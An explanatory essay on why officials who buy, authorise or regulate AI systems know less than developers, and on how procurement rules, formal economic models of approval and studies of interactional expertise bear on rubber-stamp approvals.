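# The technical literacy gap between AI developers and the officials who approve their systems

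## Who approves AI systems and what a rubber stamp is

The technical literacy gap is the difference in understanding between the people who build AI systems and approvers, the officials who must consent before a government buys a system, runs it or allows it on the market. Approvers rarely have the developer's training data, engineers or record of failed tests. The developer knows things about the system that the approver does not, which economists call information asymmetry.

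Governments have long bought bridges and aircraft from people who understood them better, but AI is harder to check for two reasons. First, independent experts are scarce because companies do most of the leading work. Industry produced nearly 90 percent of the notable AI models of 2024, according to Stanford figures in *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), an audit of US government purchases by GAO, Congress's audit office. In *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, a policy brief for the Canadian institute Mila, Von Knebel writes that the expertise needed to regulate the most advanced systems is almost entirely inside the companies being regulated. Second, well-defined, universal tests of AI do not yet exist, as officials at NIST, the US standards agency, told GAO.

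### Four kinds of approver

In the United States, two officials share the buyer's role. The program manager runs the purchase from requirements to delivery and has the most say over what the agency asks for. The contracting officer makes the deal binding. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *1.602-1 Authority*, contracting officers may enter into, administer or end contracts, but may sign only after ensuring that every legal requirement is met, "including clearances and approvals". Much of their job is therefore confirming that others have given their approval. The 2025 rewrite of the regulation, in a text from the Department of Energy (2025), delegates decisions to the lowest level the law permits and lets the contracting officer decide, as far as practicable, how the rules apply to a given contract.

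Buying a system and authorising its use are separate decisions, made by different people. NIST's *authorizing official* is a senior official who can "formally assume responsibility" for a system once satisfied that the risk of running it is acceptable. This official can refuse a system that the agency has already paid for.

Regulators rule on products that the government may never use. They can license a medical device or keep a product off the market. The EU AI Office, the European Commission body that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, has the power to keep products off the market. A regulator has no contract with the developer, so its access to the system depends on what the law lets it demand.

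The last person to approve a system is the minister or senior official who signs. For the riskier uses of AI, US agencies must complete an impact assessment that ends with the signature of whoever accepts the risk, under OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memo from the White House budget office. The signer need not be senior, as OMB wants "trained and accountable" officials to accept risk at the lowest appropriate level. Whatever their rank, signers usually base their decision on what others have written and can be no better informed than those writers were.

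### One purchase from start to finish

A US benefits agency might want a model to flag claims that are likely to be fraudulent before it pays them. It would have to follow both the memo on using AI and a companion memo on buying it, OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025).

The agency begins with requirements. It convenes a team from procurement, IT, privacy, civil rights and law to list the likely risks. Fraud detection in government services is on OMB's list of uses presumed to be "high-impact", meaning that the output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety, so stricter rules apply. The technical question is how to define "working". Suppose the program manager asks for 95 percent accuracy, and two claims in a hundred are fraudulent. A model that flags nobody would be 98 percent accurate, so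 it would meet the requirement without catching any fraud. More useful requirements are the share of fraud the model catches and the share of its flags that are wrong. The vendor knows what rates such models reach in practice and which claimants they get wrong, but has little reason to volunteer this information.

At the award stage, OMB tells agencies to seek demonstrations in conditions close to real use and to test competing products as far as practicable. Officials have to judge whether a model will perform as well on their own claims as it did in the demonstration. Only the vendor knows where its training data came from, how many versions it tried before choosing this one, and how the model performed for other customers. The contract also determines what the agency can find out later. If the contracting officer leaves out a right to test the model, the agency may have to pay for that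 right afterwards or go without it.

Before the model goes live, the agency has to find out whether it detects fraud in the agency's own caseload and how many honest people it flags. OMB's purchasing memo requires independent evaluations to use data that the agency chooses, that is as close as possible to the data in real use, and that the vendor cannot access. A vendor that has seen the test can tune its model to pass, and only the vendor knows whether it has done so. OMB's other memo allows an agency that cannot see the code, the model or the data to test the system in one of two ways. The agency may query the system and observe its outputs, or it may send evaluation data to the vendor and get results back. The second method gives the vendor the data that the purchasing memo tells agencies to withhold. An agency that uses it has to watch the vendor closely and ideally obtain enough detail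 to repeat the test.

A model can sometimes be tested well without looking inside it. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs a real counterpart of the imaginary system. It screens requests for advance payments of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. The staff who decide on the flagged requests also receive a random sample of other requests. They don't see risk scores and aren't told when a case came from the model. By comparing the two groups, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) found the model about three times as effective as random selection. An official with no training in machine learning could commission that test and understand the result.

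It is still easy to misread a finding that a model is three times better than a random pick at spotting fraud. If one request in fifty were fraudulent, such a model would be right about six flags in a hundred and wrong about the other 94. The actual rate is very uncertain, as DWP puts fraud and error on £0.8 billion of advances at between £0 million and £60 million. The harm to honest claimants looks modest, since the median delay for a flagged request that staff then approved was one day. But the department could measure fairness for only one legally protected characteristic, age, because too few of the flagged claimants had answered the questions about the others. The model flagged people in some age groups more often and was right about them less often. DWP decided to retrain it and keep using it in the meantime. DWP had no outside vendor for this model, whereas an agency that buys one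 has the same gaps in its data and also faces a supplier that keeps some information secret.

In NIST's *Risk Management Framework (RMF)* (2016), a senior official authorises a system by deciding whether the security and privacy risk of running it is acceptable. The decision covers only those risks, so a fraud model that keeps its data safe but accuses the wrong people could pass without difficulty. The official works from a package that contains a summary, a security and privacy plan, assessment reports and a list of weaknesses still to fix. The technical question is how serious those weaknesses are. The vendor knows which outside services its product depends on and which faults its engineers have logged but not fixed.

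Somebody ought to notice the wrong accusations during the impact assessment. OMB requires an independent reviewer inside the agency, who took no part in the development, to send comments to the person accepting the risk. But OMB sets no standard of technical skill for the reviewer, and the comments do not bind the person who receives them. The agency's Chief AI Officer can also exempt small, short pilots from the minimum practices by certifying them, and can waive individual requirements in writing.

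An agency has to keep checking that a model works after deployment, because fraudsters change their methods and vendors change their models. OMB requires contract terms that let the agency evaluate the system regularly, for instance every quarter. But it only asks agencies to consider making vendors give notice before they add new AI features, so an agency could end up running a different system from the one it approved. Even without a vendor, public scrutiny can lag years behind deployment. DWP began using algorithms to screen advances in 2021, according to Trendall's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (2026). It first published detailed information on its fairness analysis in July 2025, according to the National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error*. DWP still withholds the model's architecture and training data from its entry in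 the public register of government algorithms, *Universal Credit Advances Model*.

### What makes an approval a rubber stamp

A rubber stamp is an approval that the official would have given whether or not the system was sound. Its opposite is a discriminating review, which approves sound systems more often than flawed ones. Neither a quick decision nor a high approval rate reliably indicates a rubber stamp, though people tend to use the term for both. An official with a good automated test can reach a well-founded decision in an afternoon, and if only five systems in a thousand are flawed, a perfect reviewer approves 99.5 percent of all systems.

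Suppose that vendors submit 1,000 systems and that 100 have serious flaws. A competent reviewer catches 80 percent of the flawed systems and stops 10 percent of the sound ones, so 20 flawed systems and 810 sound ones are approved. The table compares these results with those of three reviewers who cannot tell flawed systems from sound ones.

| Reviewer | Systems approved | Flawed systems among them | Share flawed |
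|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 80% of flawed systems, wrongly stops 10% of sound ones | 830 | 20 | 2.4% |
| Approves 83% at random | 830 | 83 | 10% |
| Approves 95% regardless | 950 | 95 | 10% |
| Rejects half at random | 500 | 50 | 10% |

The competent reviewer and the one who approves 83 percent of systems at random have the same approval rate, but the second lets through four times as many flawed systems. A reviewer who rejects half at random looks strict, but their approval is no better evidence that a system is sound than approval from one who accepts 95 percent at random. Rejecting half does reduce the number of flawed systems put into use from 100 to 50, but it also blocks 450 sound ones.

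A short formula, a form of Bayes' rule, gives the general case:

odds that an approved system is flawed = odds that a submitted system is flawed × (chance that a flawed system gets approval ÷ chance that a sound one does)

For the competent reviewer this is 100/900 × 0.2/0.9 = 20/810. The review affects the odds only through the fraction in brackets. When that fraction equals 1, the review should not change anyone's beliefs, and the approval is a rubber stamp. The further it falls below 1, the more informative an approval is, and real reviewers lie somewhere along that scale.

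On these numbers, the competent reviewer stops 170 systems, 90 of which are sound. More than half of the rejected vendors will have a fair complaint, so complaints from industry are poor evidence that a reviewer does not understand the technology.

*Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026), from the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), sets a related test for the approval of an AI system's individual outputs, rather than of the system itself. The test of human review is "functional, not formal". If officials in practice ratify the AI's output without examining the underlying record, agencies must treat that output as a principal basis for the decision, whatever the nominal review step. The test depends on where the justification for a decision comes from, so it covers officials who sign without reading. It would not cover an official who reads the whole file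 conscientiously and records an independent conclusion but still cannot tell a sound system from a flawed one, though that approval is also a rubber stamp by the definition used here.

### Why an approval can be empty

Lack of technical knowledge is the obvious explanation for rubber-stamp approval. For example, an official may have the test results, the time to read them and the right to refuse, but not recognize that the test set is too similar to the training data.

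Other officials could recognise a flaw but cannot look for it, because they face a deadline, have a summary when they need the data, or have no means of running the model themselves. Von Knebel describes a version of this as "information capture", in which companies overwhelm regulators with complex material, or give them a favourable selection of it, until decisions rest solely on what the industry has supplied. Lack of time can make a skilled reviewer much less effective. If the competent reviewer in the example has time to examine only one submission in ten and approves the rest unread, 92 of the 983 approvals are flawed, or 9.4 percent, which is hardly better than no review at all.

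Some officials know that a system is flawed but cannot stop it. The minister may have announced the launch date, the old system may already be off, or a superior may sign despite the reviewer's comments on file. If someone overrules every one of the competent reviewer's refusals, all 1,000 systems go through, including the 10 percent that are flawed, just as they would if the reviewer knew nothing.

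The three failures look similar from outside because each ends with an official approving a system that later goes wrong, but they need different remedies. Training does little for an official who has no access to the model, access does little for one who cannot interpret the results, and neither helps one whose refusal carries no weight. A record of bad approvals alone is therefore weak evidence that the officials lacked expertise. Stronger evidence would be officials with enough time, access and authority missing flaws that better-trained colleagues catch. Officials probably lacked power if a superior overrode their written objections, and probably lacked access if they found the flaws once they could run the model.

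## Formal models of an approver who knows less than the developer

A mathematical model can separate a lack of knowledge from a lack of time or power, because its author sets what the official knows and holds the other two fixed. The usual starting point is *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997), which distinguishes formal authority, the legal right to decide, from real authority, actual control over the decision. Its examples are mostly boards and managers, but the same structure fits an official and a developer.

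### Who decides when the official knows less

Several projects are possible, and at first they all look the same. The official gets B from their favourite project, and the developer gets b from theirs. For each party, at least one project would be very bad.

Both sides then investigate. With probability E, the official learns what every project is worth, and otherwise learns nothing. The same is true of the developer, with probability e. Raising either probability takes effort, and each further increase takes more effort than the last.

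An informed developer proposes the project it likes best. An informed official ignores the proposal and picks their own favourite. An uninformed official accepts the proposal, because the developer's favourite benefits the official on average, while choosing blindly risks picking a very bad project. If neither side is informed, no project goes ahead. The developer therefore has real authority with probability (1 − E)e, where E is the probability that the official is informed and e is the probability that the developer is informed.

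The last part of the model is congruence, the degree to which the two sides want the same thing. When the developer's favourite goes ahead, the official gets αB on average, where 0 < α ≤ 1. When the official's favourite goes ahead, the developer gets βb. A vendor that earns a fee for every claim its model flags has low congruence with a benefits agency, and paying it only for confirmed fraud would raise that congruence.

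The payoffs are:

official's payoff = EB + (1 − E)eαB − g_P(E)

developer's payoff = Eβb + (1 − E)eb − g_A(e)

The last term in each line is the cost of investigating. Each side investigates until a little more effort costs as much as it brings in, which gives two first-order conditions:

(1 − αe)B = g_P′(E)

(1 − E)b = g_A′(e)

The first condition implies that the official investigates harder when more is at stake, congruence is lower and the developer is less likely to be informed. The second implies that the developer investigates harder when it has more to gain and the official is less likely to overrule it.

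Suppose e is 0.9 and B is 1. An official with E = 0.2 leaves the decision to the developer in 72 percent of cases, and one with E = 0.5 does so in 45 percent. If congruence is 0.6, raising E from 0.2 to 0.5 increases the official's payoff before costs from 0.632 to 0.77. If congruence is 0.95, the payoff rises only from 0.884 to 0.9275. The gain is about three times as large at the lower congruence, where the official's and developer's interests diverge more.

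The formulas also give the value of the right to decide. If the official gave that right to the developer and both sides kept investigating as before, the official would lose Ee(1 − α)B. At congruence 0.6, the loss is 0.18 for the better-informed official and 0.072 for the other. The loss is zero for an official who never learns anything, since formal authority matters only when both sides are informed and disagree.

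That last result is too pessimistic for many real approvals, because it depends on the official preferring the developer's favourite project to no project. In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole add a project that would harm the official, and assume that the official can verify whatever the developer discloses. An uninformed official can then refuse to sign until the developer has ruled out the harmful project. So officials who could never have found a flaw alone can still get useful information from a developer if they are willing to refuse and able to check the answer, which usually takes much less skill than building the system.

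Heavy workloads and deadlines have the same effect as ignorance. In an extension of the model, one superior divides a limited amount of attention among several subordinates. If the developers' efforts stay fixed, doubling the number of files halves the superior's chance of being informed about each. When an official's E falls from 0.5 to 0.25, the share of cases left to the developer rises from 45 to 67.5 percent. In another extension, a superior with a short deadline makes only a cursory check, and one who trusts the subordinate enough makes none.

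### When the developer responds

So far e has stayed at 0.9. But a developer gets its way only when the official stays uninformed, so a better-informed official gives it less reason to investigate. How much less depends on the developer's costs, which Aghion and Tirole do not estimate. The table uses two invented cost curves. In one, the cost of each extra point of certainty rises so steeply near the top that e falls only to 0.85. In the other, that cost rises in a straight line, and e falls to 0.56.

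| Official's payoff before costs | Congruence 0.6 | Congruence 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| E = 0.2, e = 0.9 | 0.632 | 0.884 |
| E = 0.5, e stays at 0.9 | 0.770 | 0.928 |
| E = 0.5, e falls to 0.85 | 0.755 | 0.903 |
| E = 0.5, e falls to 0.56 | 0.669 | 0.767 |

The official in the bottom right cell has learned more but is worse off. Neither side is informed in 22 percent of cases, up from 8 percent at the start, and an official who mostly agrees with the developer has little to gain from overruling it.

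But this is a weak argument for keeping officials ignorant. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the subordinate searches for good ideas. They contrast this with monitoring, where both sides know in advance what counts as wrong, as with embezzlement or tax evasion, and closer checking improves behaviour. Much of the work of approving an AI system is monitoring in this sense. For example, both sides know that a vendor shouldn't train its model on the test data, and a vendor that expects a competent check has more reason not to. Checks are more likely to discourage developers when officials start to redesign the product.

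The model also gives vendors a reason to withhold information. Sharing information that makes the official's investigation easier benefits the developer only if β is greater than e. With e at 0.9, the developer would have to expect more than 90 percent of its best possible payoff from whatever the official chose. Few vendors are likely to expect that from a sceptical buyer, so an agency that wants test records should require them in the contract.

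### When only the industry understands the field

Aghion and Tirole's official can investigate without the developer's help. McCarty drops that assumption in *The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry* (2017). In his model, a legislature decides whether to let an agency regulate a firm, in a field where only the firm knows what different policies would do. The agency can learn only by watching the firm regulate itself. As the field becomes more complex, the rules move closer to what the firm wants.

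This drift can happen without bribery or laziness. Suppose every developer of hiring software tests for bias in the same way, and an agency suspects that the test is too easy. The agency can roughly predict the effects of making that test compulsory, but not whether a stricter one would catch more discrimination or just reject sound products. If it is cautious, it will therefore stay close to current practice, which the industry chose.

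McCarty also finds that the firm invests less in regulating itself when the agency's aims differ from its own, because it fears that the agency will use the results for its own ends. For example, a company that invents a better test for dangerous behaviour may give the regulator grounds to block its next product. An agency that relies on the firm's expertise could therefore have less to learn from when their aims differ.

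How far this applies to AI depends on whether officials have any source of expertise outside the companies. Von Knebel's view that the relevant expertise sits almost entirely inside them fits McCarty's premise. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a quantitative study of the evidence that commenters put before US federal AI policymakers, gives some grounds for doubt. Organisations differed significantly in how much evidence they introduced and of what type, but many participated actively as "honest brokers". However, the study mostly covers the supply of evidence, and an agency still needs someone who can judge the quality of what it receives.

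### Applicants who choose the evidence

Approvers of AI systems often rely on tests that the developer ran. Henry and Ottaviani (2019), in *Research and the Approval Process*, model this situation with drugs in mind. A firm pays for research, and everyone sees the results as they arrive. The firm gains the same amount from approval whether the product is good or bad. The approver gains from approving a good product and loses from approving a bad one, so there is a break-even belief, q, at which approving and refusing are equally attractive:

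q × gain from a good product = (1 − q) × loss from a bad product

If the firm can apply only once and the approver can only accept or refuse, the firm stops its research as soon as the evidence reaches q, because more research could only put the approval at risk. It also gives up on a product once the results are bad enough that further research would not pay.

Take the 1,000 systems of the earlier example, of which 100 have serious flaws, and suppose that approving a flawed system does 19 times as much harm as approving a sound one does good. The break-even belief is 95 percent. A system picked at random is sound with a probability of only 90 percent, so the approver will refuse unless there is evidence. When research is free and delay costs nothing, the chance that a flawed system gets approval is:

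(0.9 ÷ 0.1) × (0.05 ÷ 0.95) = 0.47

All 900 sound systems and about 47 flawed ones get through. The review stops more than half of the flawed systems and none of the sound ones, but the harm from the 47 exactly cancels the good from the 900, so the approver would do as well by refusing everything. If a flawed system did only four times as much harm as a sound one does good, the break-even belief would be 80 percent. The approver would then accept an untested system, and the firm would not test.

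This approver understands every result. The loss comes from the firm's control over when to stop research, which training the approver would not change. Henry and Ottaviani compare two remedies. The first lets the approver ask for more research. The approver then requires stronger evidence than q, but because the process is longer and more expensive, the firm gives up earlier on products whose first results are poor, including some good ones. The second has the approver commit to a standard before the research starts. The best such standard is a little more lenient than the one the approver would otherwise insist on, because leniency keeps the firm testing. Both sides do at least as well under it. If research is free and delay does no harm, commitment removes both kinds of error.

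US drug regulators acquired these powers after disasters. Congress set up a formal approval process in 1938, after about 106 people died from a medicine that contained a toxic solvent, and regulators gradually gained the power to demand more evidence. After thalidomide caused thousands of severe birth defects, amendments in 1962 moved regulation towards standards fixed in advance. However, Henry and Ottaviani find that when research is expensive or delay is harmful, society can do better by letting the firm decide when to apply, because strict approval would keep too many good products from ever being submitted. Testing software is usually cheaper than running a clinical trial, so the case for a fixed standard should be stronger for AI, but that standard is hard to write while AI lacks universal tests.

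*Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (Carpenter and Ting, 2007) models a firm that starts out knowing more than the regulator, whereas the firm in Henry and Ottaviani's model has no private information. Suppose a firm privately estimates its product's chance of passing a trial at either 40 or 30 percent, with as much confidence as ten earlier trials would give, and the regulator wants at least 41 percent. One public success raises the firm's estimate to 45 percent for the better product and 36 percent for the worse one, so only the better product meets the standard, but the regulator sees the same single success in both cases.

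The regulator's best response is sometimes to refuse applications at random, which makes applying less worthwhile for firms with weaker products. This keeps out the worst products but not those just below the standard, and it turns away some good ones. A regulator who knew what the firm knew and could run its own experiments would avoid both errors, and in this model that is the only benefit of having the firm's information and the ability to run tests.

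Carpenter and Ting give another reason to distrust approval rates. Of 16,723 drug candidates with reliable development records, companies had submitted only 2,789 to the US regulator. They had abandoned the others or left them undecided, in some cases presumably because they expected a refusal. A regulator who never refuses anything may be approving products without scrutiny, or may be so strict that nobody applies with a bad product. Aghion and Tirole make the same point about measuring real authority by how often superiors overrule subordinates. The count has to allow for proposals that subordinates never made because they knew their superiors would say no.

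### Flaws that an expert cannot check either

All these models overstate what an expert can learn. Aghion and Tirole's official learns either everything or nothing, and Henry and Ottaviani's approver never misreads a result. With an AI system, even an excellent engineer may have no test for the property that matters. If the best available methods cannot raise E above 0.3, then at congruence 0.6 expertise can add at most 0.046 for an official who starts at 0.2, a third of the gain from reaching 0.5.

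Partial checking also changes what developers work on. *Regulatory Quality Under Imperfect Oversight* (Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson 2007) models an overseer who can only veto an agency's proposed regulations and who sees only some of the agency's effort. Oversight can improve the regulations, but the agency does too much of the visible work and too little of the rest. An AI vendor would likewise polish its documentation and benchmark scores and spend less time looking for failures that nobody had asked about. More expertise helps more if it lets the official see more of the vendor's work than if it leads the official to demand more documents.

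Another response is to judge the system by its results rather than its workings. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) defines a regulatory requirement as a rule that passes or fails a provider based on the evidence its model generates, for instance by setting a minimum for accuracy or performance on the worst-served group. Providers know their own models and decide whether to enter the market under that rule. The official does not have to understand the model's internals but must account for statistical uncertainty in the evidence. Choosing the measure also takes expertise, since a rule based on accuracy alone would admit the fraud model that flags nobody.

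### Liability as a partial substitute

Making a developer pay for the harm its system caused would bring its interests closer to the official's. In the worked example, which uses invented numbers, closer interests help the less-informed official more than better information does. Raising congruence from 0.6 to 0.95 lifts the official's payoff from 0.632 to 0.884, while raising E to 0.5 and leaving congruence unchanged lifts it only to 0.77.

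*Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) examines when liability can replace approval. Without regulation, the firm in the model launches its product at once and never withdraws it. If the firm must pay for all the damage a bad product does and captures all the benefit of a good one, it will test, launch and withdraw exactly as society would want, without an approver. But many good products benefit people who never pay the firm. Full liability then discourages firms from developing them, so the best policy is more lenient. The greater these wider benefits, the more society should rely on approval and the less on liability.

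They see this pattern in the approval of drugs and aircraft. Drugs take an average of twelve years to go from preclinical testing to approval, while the Boeing 737 MAX was approved after less than two years of tests. They suggest that aircraft safety depends more on the threat of liability than on strict approval. But two 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months of each other, so the example also shows that the threat of liability does not guarantee care.

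Liability works only if somebody finds the harm, traces it to the product and makes the developer pay. With a benefits model, any of these steps may fail. An honest claimant whose payment arrives a day late has little reason to sue and may never learn that a model was involved. A small vendor cannot pay more than it owns, so damages above that amount do not change its behaviour.

*Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson 2026) makes the broader case for relying on courts. Dickinson argues that legislatures and agencies cannot gather the detailed, fast-changing knowledge that good AI rules would require, and that large technology companies will shape whatever rules emerge. He also argues that the general law of torts and contracts already deals with fraud and injury, whatever the technology. One strength of this argument is that courts examine harms that have already happened, which is easier than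 predicting harms that may never occur, as an approver must. But judges still need to know why the system failed, and the company still holds most of the evidence. Liability therefore delays part of the need for expertise until a case reaches court.

Approval can also weaken liability. In 2008 the US Supreme Court sided with the maker of an approved medical device, but in 2009 it held that federal approval does not protect a drug's maker from product liability suits under state law. Where approval does shield a company, approval without real scrutiny is worse than no approval, because it removes one of the company's reasons to be careful without replacing it.

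### Developers who do not know their own systems' flaws

Information asymmetry requires the developer to know something the official does not. Developers may be as surprised as anyone by what their systems do, and then they have no hidden knowledge for an official to extract. In Aghion and Tirole's formula, the developer's ignorance makes an informed official more valuable. If e is 0.3, raising E from 0.2 to 0.5 is worth 0.21 even at congruence 0.95, about five times as much as when e is 0.9. Officials can sometimes learn what a developer cannot. For example, a benefits agency has its own case files, and its staff know which honest claimants have records that look suspicious.

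However, the model assumes too optimistically that an uninformed developer will admit its ignorance and recommend doing nothing. A company that earns the same from approval whether or not its product is sound, like the firm in Henry and Ottaviani's model, has an incentive to propose the product anyway.

*Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2024) models an activity that is hard to undo and whose effects on others become clearer only after it starts. The regulator can decide once or review the decision later, and committing never to review it is sometimes best. Henry and colleagues add a withdrawal standard, a level of bad news at which the product must come off the market. Applying such a standard to an AI system requires someone who can recognise bad news, and DWP's random comparison sample is one inexpensive way to get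 such news. An agency that has already dismantled its old system will need much worse results before it switches off the new one, because it is harder to go back.

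## Kinds of expertise and how much an approver needs

The formal models reduce an official's knowledge to one number, the chance of finding out what a project is worth. But officials may know a system's purpose very well, its test results roughly and its code not at all. *Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) distinguishes two kinds of knowledge that this number combines. Contributory expertise is the ability to do the technical work oneself, such as training a model or building a test for it. Interactional expertise is the ability to discuss and judge technical work competently without being able to do it.

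People acquire interactional expertise by talking with practitioners for a long time. Collins and Evans argue that it can make someone as good as a practitioner at technical judgements, but not at doing the work. In their view, managers of technical projects rely on it and peer review would be impossible without it. Program managers and regulators' reviewers do similar work, so it matters to them whether Collins and Evans are right.

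### The imitation games

Collins and Evans test for interactional expertise with an imitation game. A judge from a group questions two hidden people, a member and an outsider pretending to be one, and guesses which is which. In their best-known version, colour-blind people were indistinguishable from people who see colour, according to the researchers' account in Mind Hacks' *What do you need to do to be considered an expert?* (2008). *Experiments with interactional expertise* (Collins, Evans and colleagues, 2006) reports that people generally passed as full members if they were well versed in the group's language, but not if they lacked that exposure. But colour-blind people have heard others talk about colour all their lives, and no official will spend that long among machine-learning engineers.

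Collins himself is a closer parallel. He spent about a decade among physicists trying to detect gravitational waves, but could not do their calculations or help build their apparatus. *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016) describes two games. In the first, a physicist put seven technical questions to Collins and to another physicist, and nine more physicists read the anonymous answers. Seven of the nine could not tell who was who, and the other two took Collins for the physicist.

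He tried again in 2015, after several years of going to about one meeting a year. Other scientists and some social scientists also answered the eight new questions, and several groups marked the shuffled answers. The highest possible score was 32.

| Who answered | Marks from 4 specialist physicists | Marks from 2 social scientists who knew Collins's work | Marks from 2 other social scientists | Marks from Collins |
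|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 specialist physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 | 23 |
| 3 astronomers and astrophysicists | 19 | 23 | 17 | 13 |
| 2 social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 20 | 19 | 11 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 | 28 |

The specialists rated Collins almost as highly as their own colleagues. The astronomers and astrophysicists worked in the same department as specialists in the field, but scored only slightly higher than the social scientists. A computer scientist who has never evaluated a language model may likewise be less help than an approver would expect from the job title.

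An approver's job is closer to marking answers than to writing them. Collins separated the specialists from the two weaker groups at least as sharply as the physicists did. The social scientists who did not know his work gave every group between 17 and 20, so approval by officials in their position would provide no real check, however carefully they read. Two physicists from other fields marked the answers later. One gave the specialists 25 and everyone else 18 or 19, while the other's marks were close to random. With so few markers, these results are only suggestive.

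*The Modified Imitation Game* (Arsal, Suss and colleagues, 2021) tested more judges. They read or listened to accounts of crossing a street and decided which came from blind people and which from sighted people pretending to be blind. The study's estimates imply that an unbiased judge would be right about 68 percent of the time if blind, 63 percent if a sighted specialist who teaches blind people to get around, and 59 percent if a sighted person with little contact with blind people. Guessing would give 50 percent. The specialists had master's degrees in the subject and an average of 13 years' experience, so extensive professional contact seems to have produced only a modest gain. Even that gain is uncertain, because there were only 39 specialists. The genuine accounts were also nearly twice as long as the fakes, which may have helped all three groups tell them apart. All three groups leaned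 towards accepting accounts as genuine, and approvers with the same tendency would let flawed systems through.

### What passing does not show

The rules of Collins's first game barred mathematical questions. In Physics World's *Spot the physicist*, a reviewer objects that mathematics is central to the field, and that a physicist from another specialism would referee a paper better than a sociologist who could succeed at the game. The astronomers' low scores are evidence against this, but the questions they answered mostly called for explanation rather than calculation. The objection matters for AI because many flaws show up only in the numbers. An official could talk fluently about bias testing and still not notice that a sample is too small to reveal any bias.

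No one planted mistakes in these games for the players to find. The nearest thing to catching an error is an argument from 2000, reproduced by Collins and Evans, between Collins and Barry Barish, the director of the LIGO gravitational-wave project. Barish maintained that a 40-metre prototype had already shown low enough noise, and that the 4-kilometre detectors needed only their extra length to reach the target. Collins asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, which the large detectors would need, and it had not. Barish agreed that a new configuration could bring new noise, but only of a kind he considered a matter of routine engineering. Collins had found a mismatch between the test and the use without being able to do the physics. He could not tell whether the mismatch mattered, and he accepted that the scientists should decide, because they had to answer for the decision.

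Interactional expertise also goes out of date. In the 2015 game, Collins marked down the physicists' answers about why one might build a detector underground because he was sure they were wrong. His own explanation had been right ten years earlier, but physicists in the field had since changed their minds. AI changes faster, so an approver who has lost touch with it could soon reject sound systems for outdated reasons.

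Knowing whom to believe is a further skill. In 1996 the physicist Joseph Weber published a paper linking bursts of gamma rays to gravitational waves that he said he had detected years before. Collins asked around and found that nobody else in the field had read it, because Weber had lost so much credibility. To outsiders, the paper looked as if it might win a Nobel prize. An official who has only a vendor's technical report has the same problem. If specialists stopped trusting the report's main benchmark a year ago, the official will not learn that from the report.

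Collins and Evans therefore judge interactional expertise in a research field by how long someone has spent in conversation with its core experts, and whether that person can tell credible papers from the rest without an explanation. They do not count classroom teaching as a route to it, and a short course in AI falls far short of this standard. Selinger and Mix (2004), in *On interactional expertise*, wanted a stricter definition still, and objected to Collins's treatment of activists, journalists and some science administrators as equivalent experts. But most approvers need something narrower than fluency in a whole field. When Collins wrote about how physicists confirm a detection, he likewise found he could manage without up-to-date knowledge of how the detectors worked.

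### The intelligent customer

An expert official can leave, so the nuclear industry expects organisations as well as individuals to have expertise. In Britain, the company that holds a nuclear site licence remains responsible for safety however much work it contracts out. It has to be an "intelligent customer", which means it knows enough to specify, question and accept the work others do for it. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's guide for its inspectors, *Licensee Core Safety and Intelligent Customer Capabilities* (2024), covers this.

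The licensee must keep enough of its own staff to understand the plant's hazards and its safety case (the documented argument that the plant is safe) and to control what happens on site. It can contract out design, analysis, construction and maintenance, but it remains responsible for the result and must be able to specify what it needs, supervise the work and review it technically. ONR has separate guidance on the design authority, the part of the organisation that maintains knowledge of the plant's design, including what that group needs to know.

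Inspectors can check much of this against the nuclear baseline, the licensee's record of the posts and skills it needs to stay safe. Under the Nuclear Institute's industry guide, *Nuclear Baselines and Management of Organisational Change* (2025), licensees define their nuclear activities and then decide which capabilities are core and which they will outsource. An inspector can compare the baseline with the people in post and look for skills that only one person has. For a more searching test, the inspector can pick a contractor's analysis and ask the licensee's staff why they accepted it. The licence also requires the licensee to control reorganisations and staff cuts that could affect safety.

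A government agency that buys AI is in much the same position as the licensee, since it runs a system that others built. No comparable rule makes it show that its staff could question the vendor's work. If one did, an agency buying software to transcribe calls to a benefits helpline would need people who can do at least the following:

1. Specify a measurable requirement. "High accuracy" is too vague to test. "A wrong name, date or amount in no more than 2 percent of calls" is a requirement that a product can fail.
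2. Spot a test that does not match the use. The vendor may have tested its product on people reading aloud into good microphones, whereas callers are on bad lines and may be upset. This is the question that Collins put to Barish.
3. Ask for the missing result. If the helpline takes calls in English, Spanish and Vietnamese and the vendor reports figures for English and Spanish, somebody should ask about Vietnamese.
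4. Interpret an error rate by subgroup. Suppose that 5 percent of 10,000 test calls contain a serious error. That could mean 4 percent of the 9,000 calls from native speakers and 14 percent of the 1,000 others.
5. Know when to call a specialist. If the test had included only 50 non-native speakers, with errors in seven of their calls, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 26 percent. Somebody with statistical training should then say how many more calls the agency needs to test.

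None of this requires programming. The first three items depend mostly on knowing the helpline, which its staff know better than the vendor does. Collins and Evans make a similar point about citizens in scientific disputes, who more often have contributory expertise of their own than fluency in the science. The items on error rates and specialists require some statistics, which an official can learn much faster than machine learning.

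### An informed signer with specialists within reach

Agencies cannot make every signer an engineer. A cheaper arrangement gives the signing official interactional expertise and keeps people with contributory expertise within reach. The argument that this is enough has four premises:

- The signer only has to accept a system, refuse it or ask for more evidence.
- People can learn to judge technical work without learning to do it.
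- Specialists who do not depend on the developer can do the checks that need hands-on skill.
- The signer knows when to call the specialists and understands what they report.

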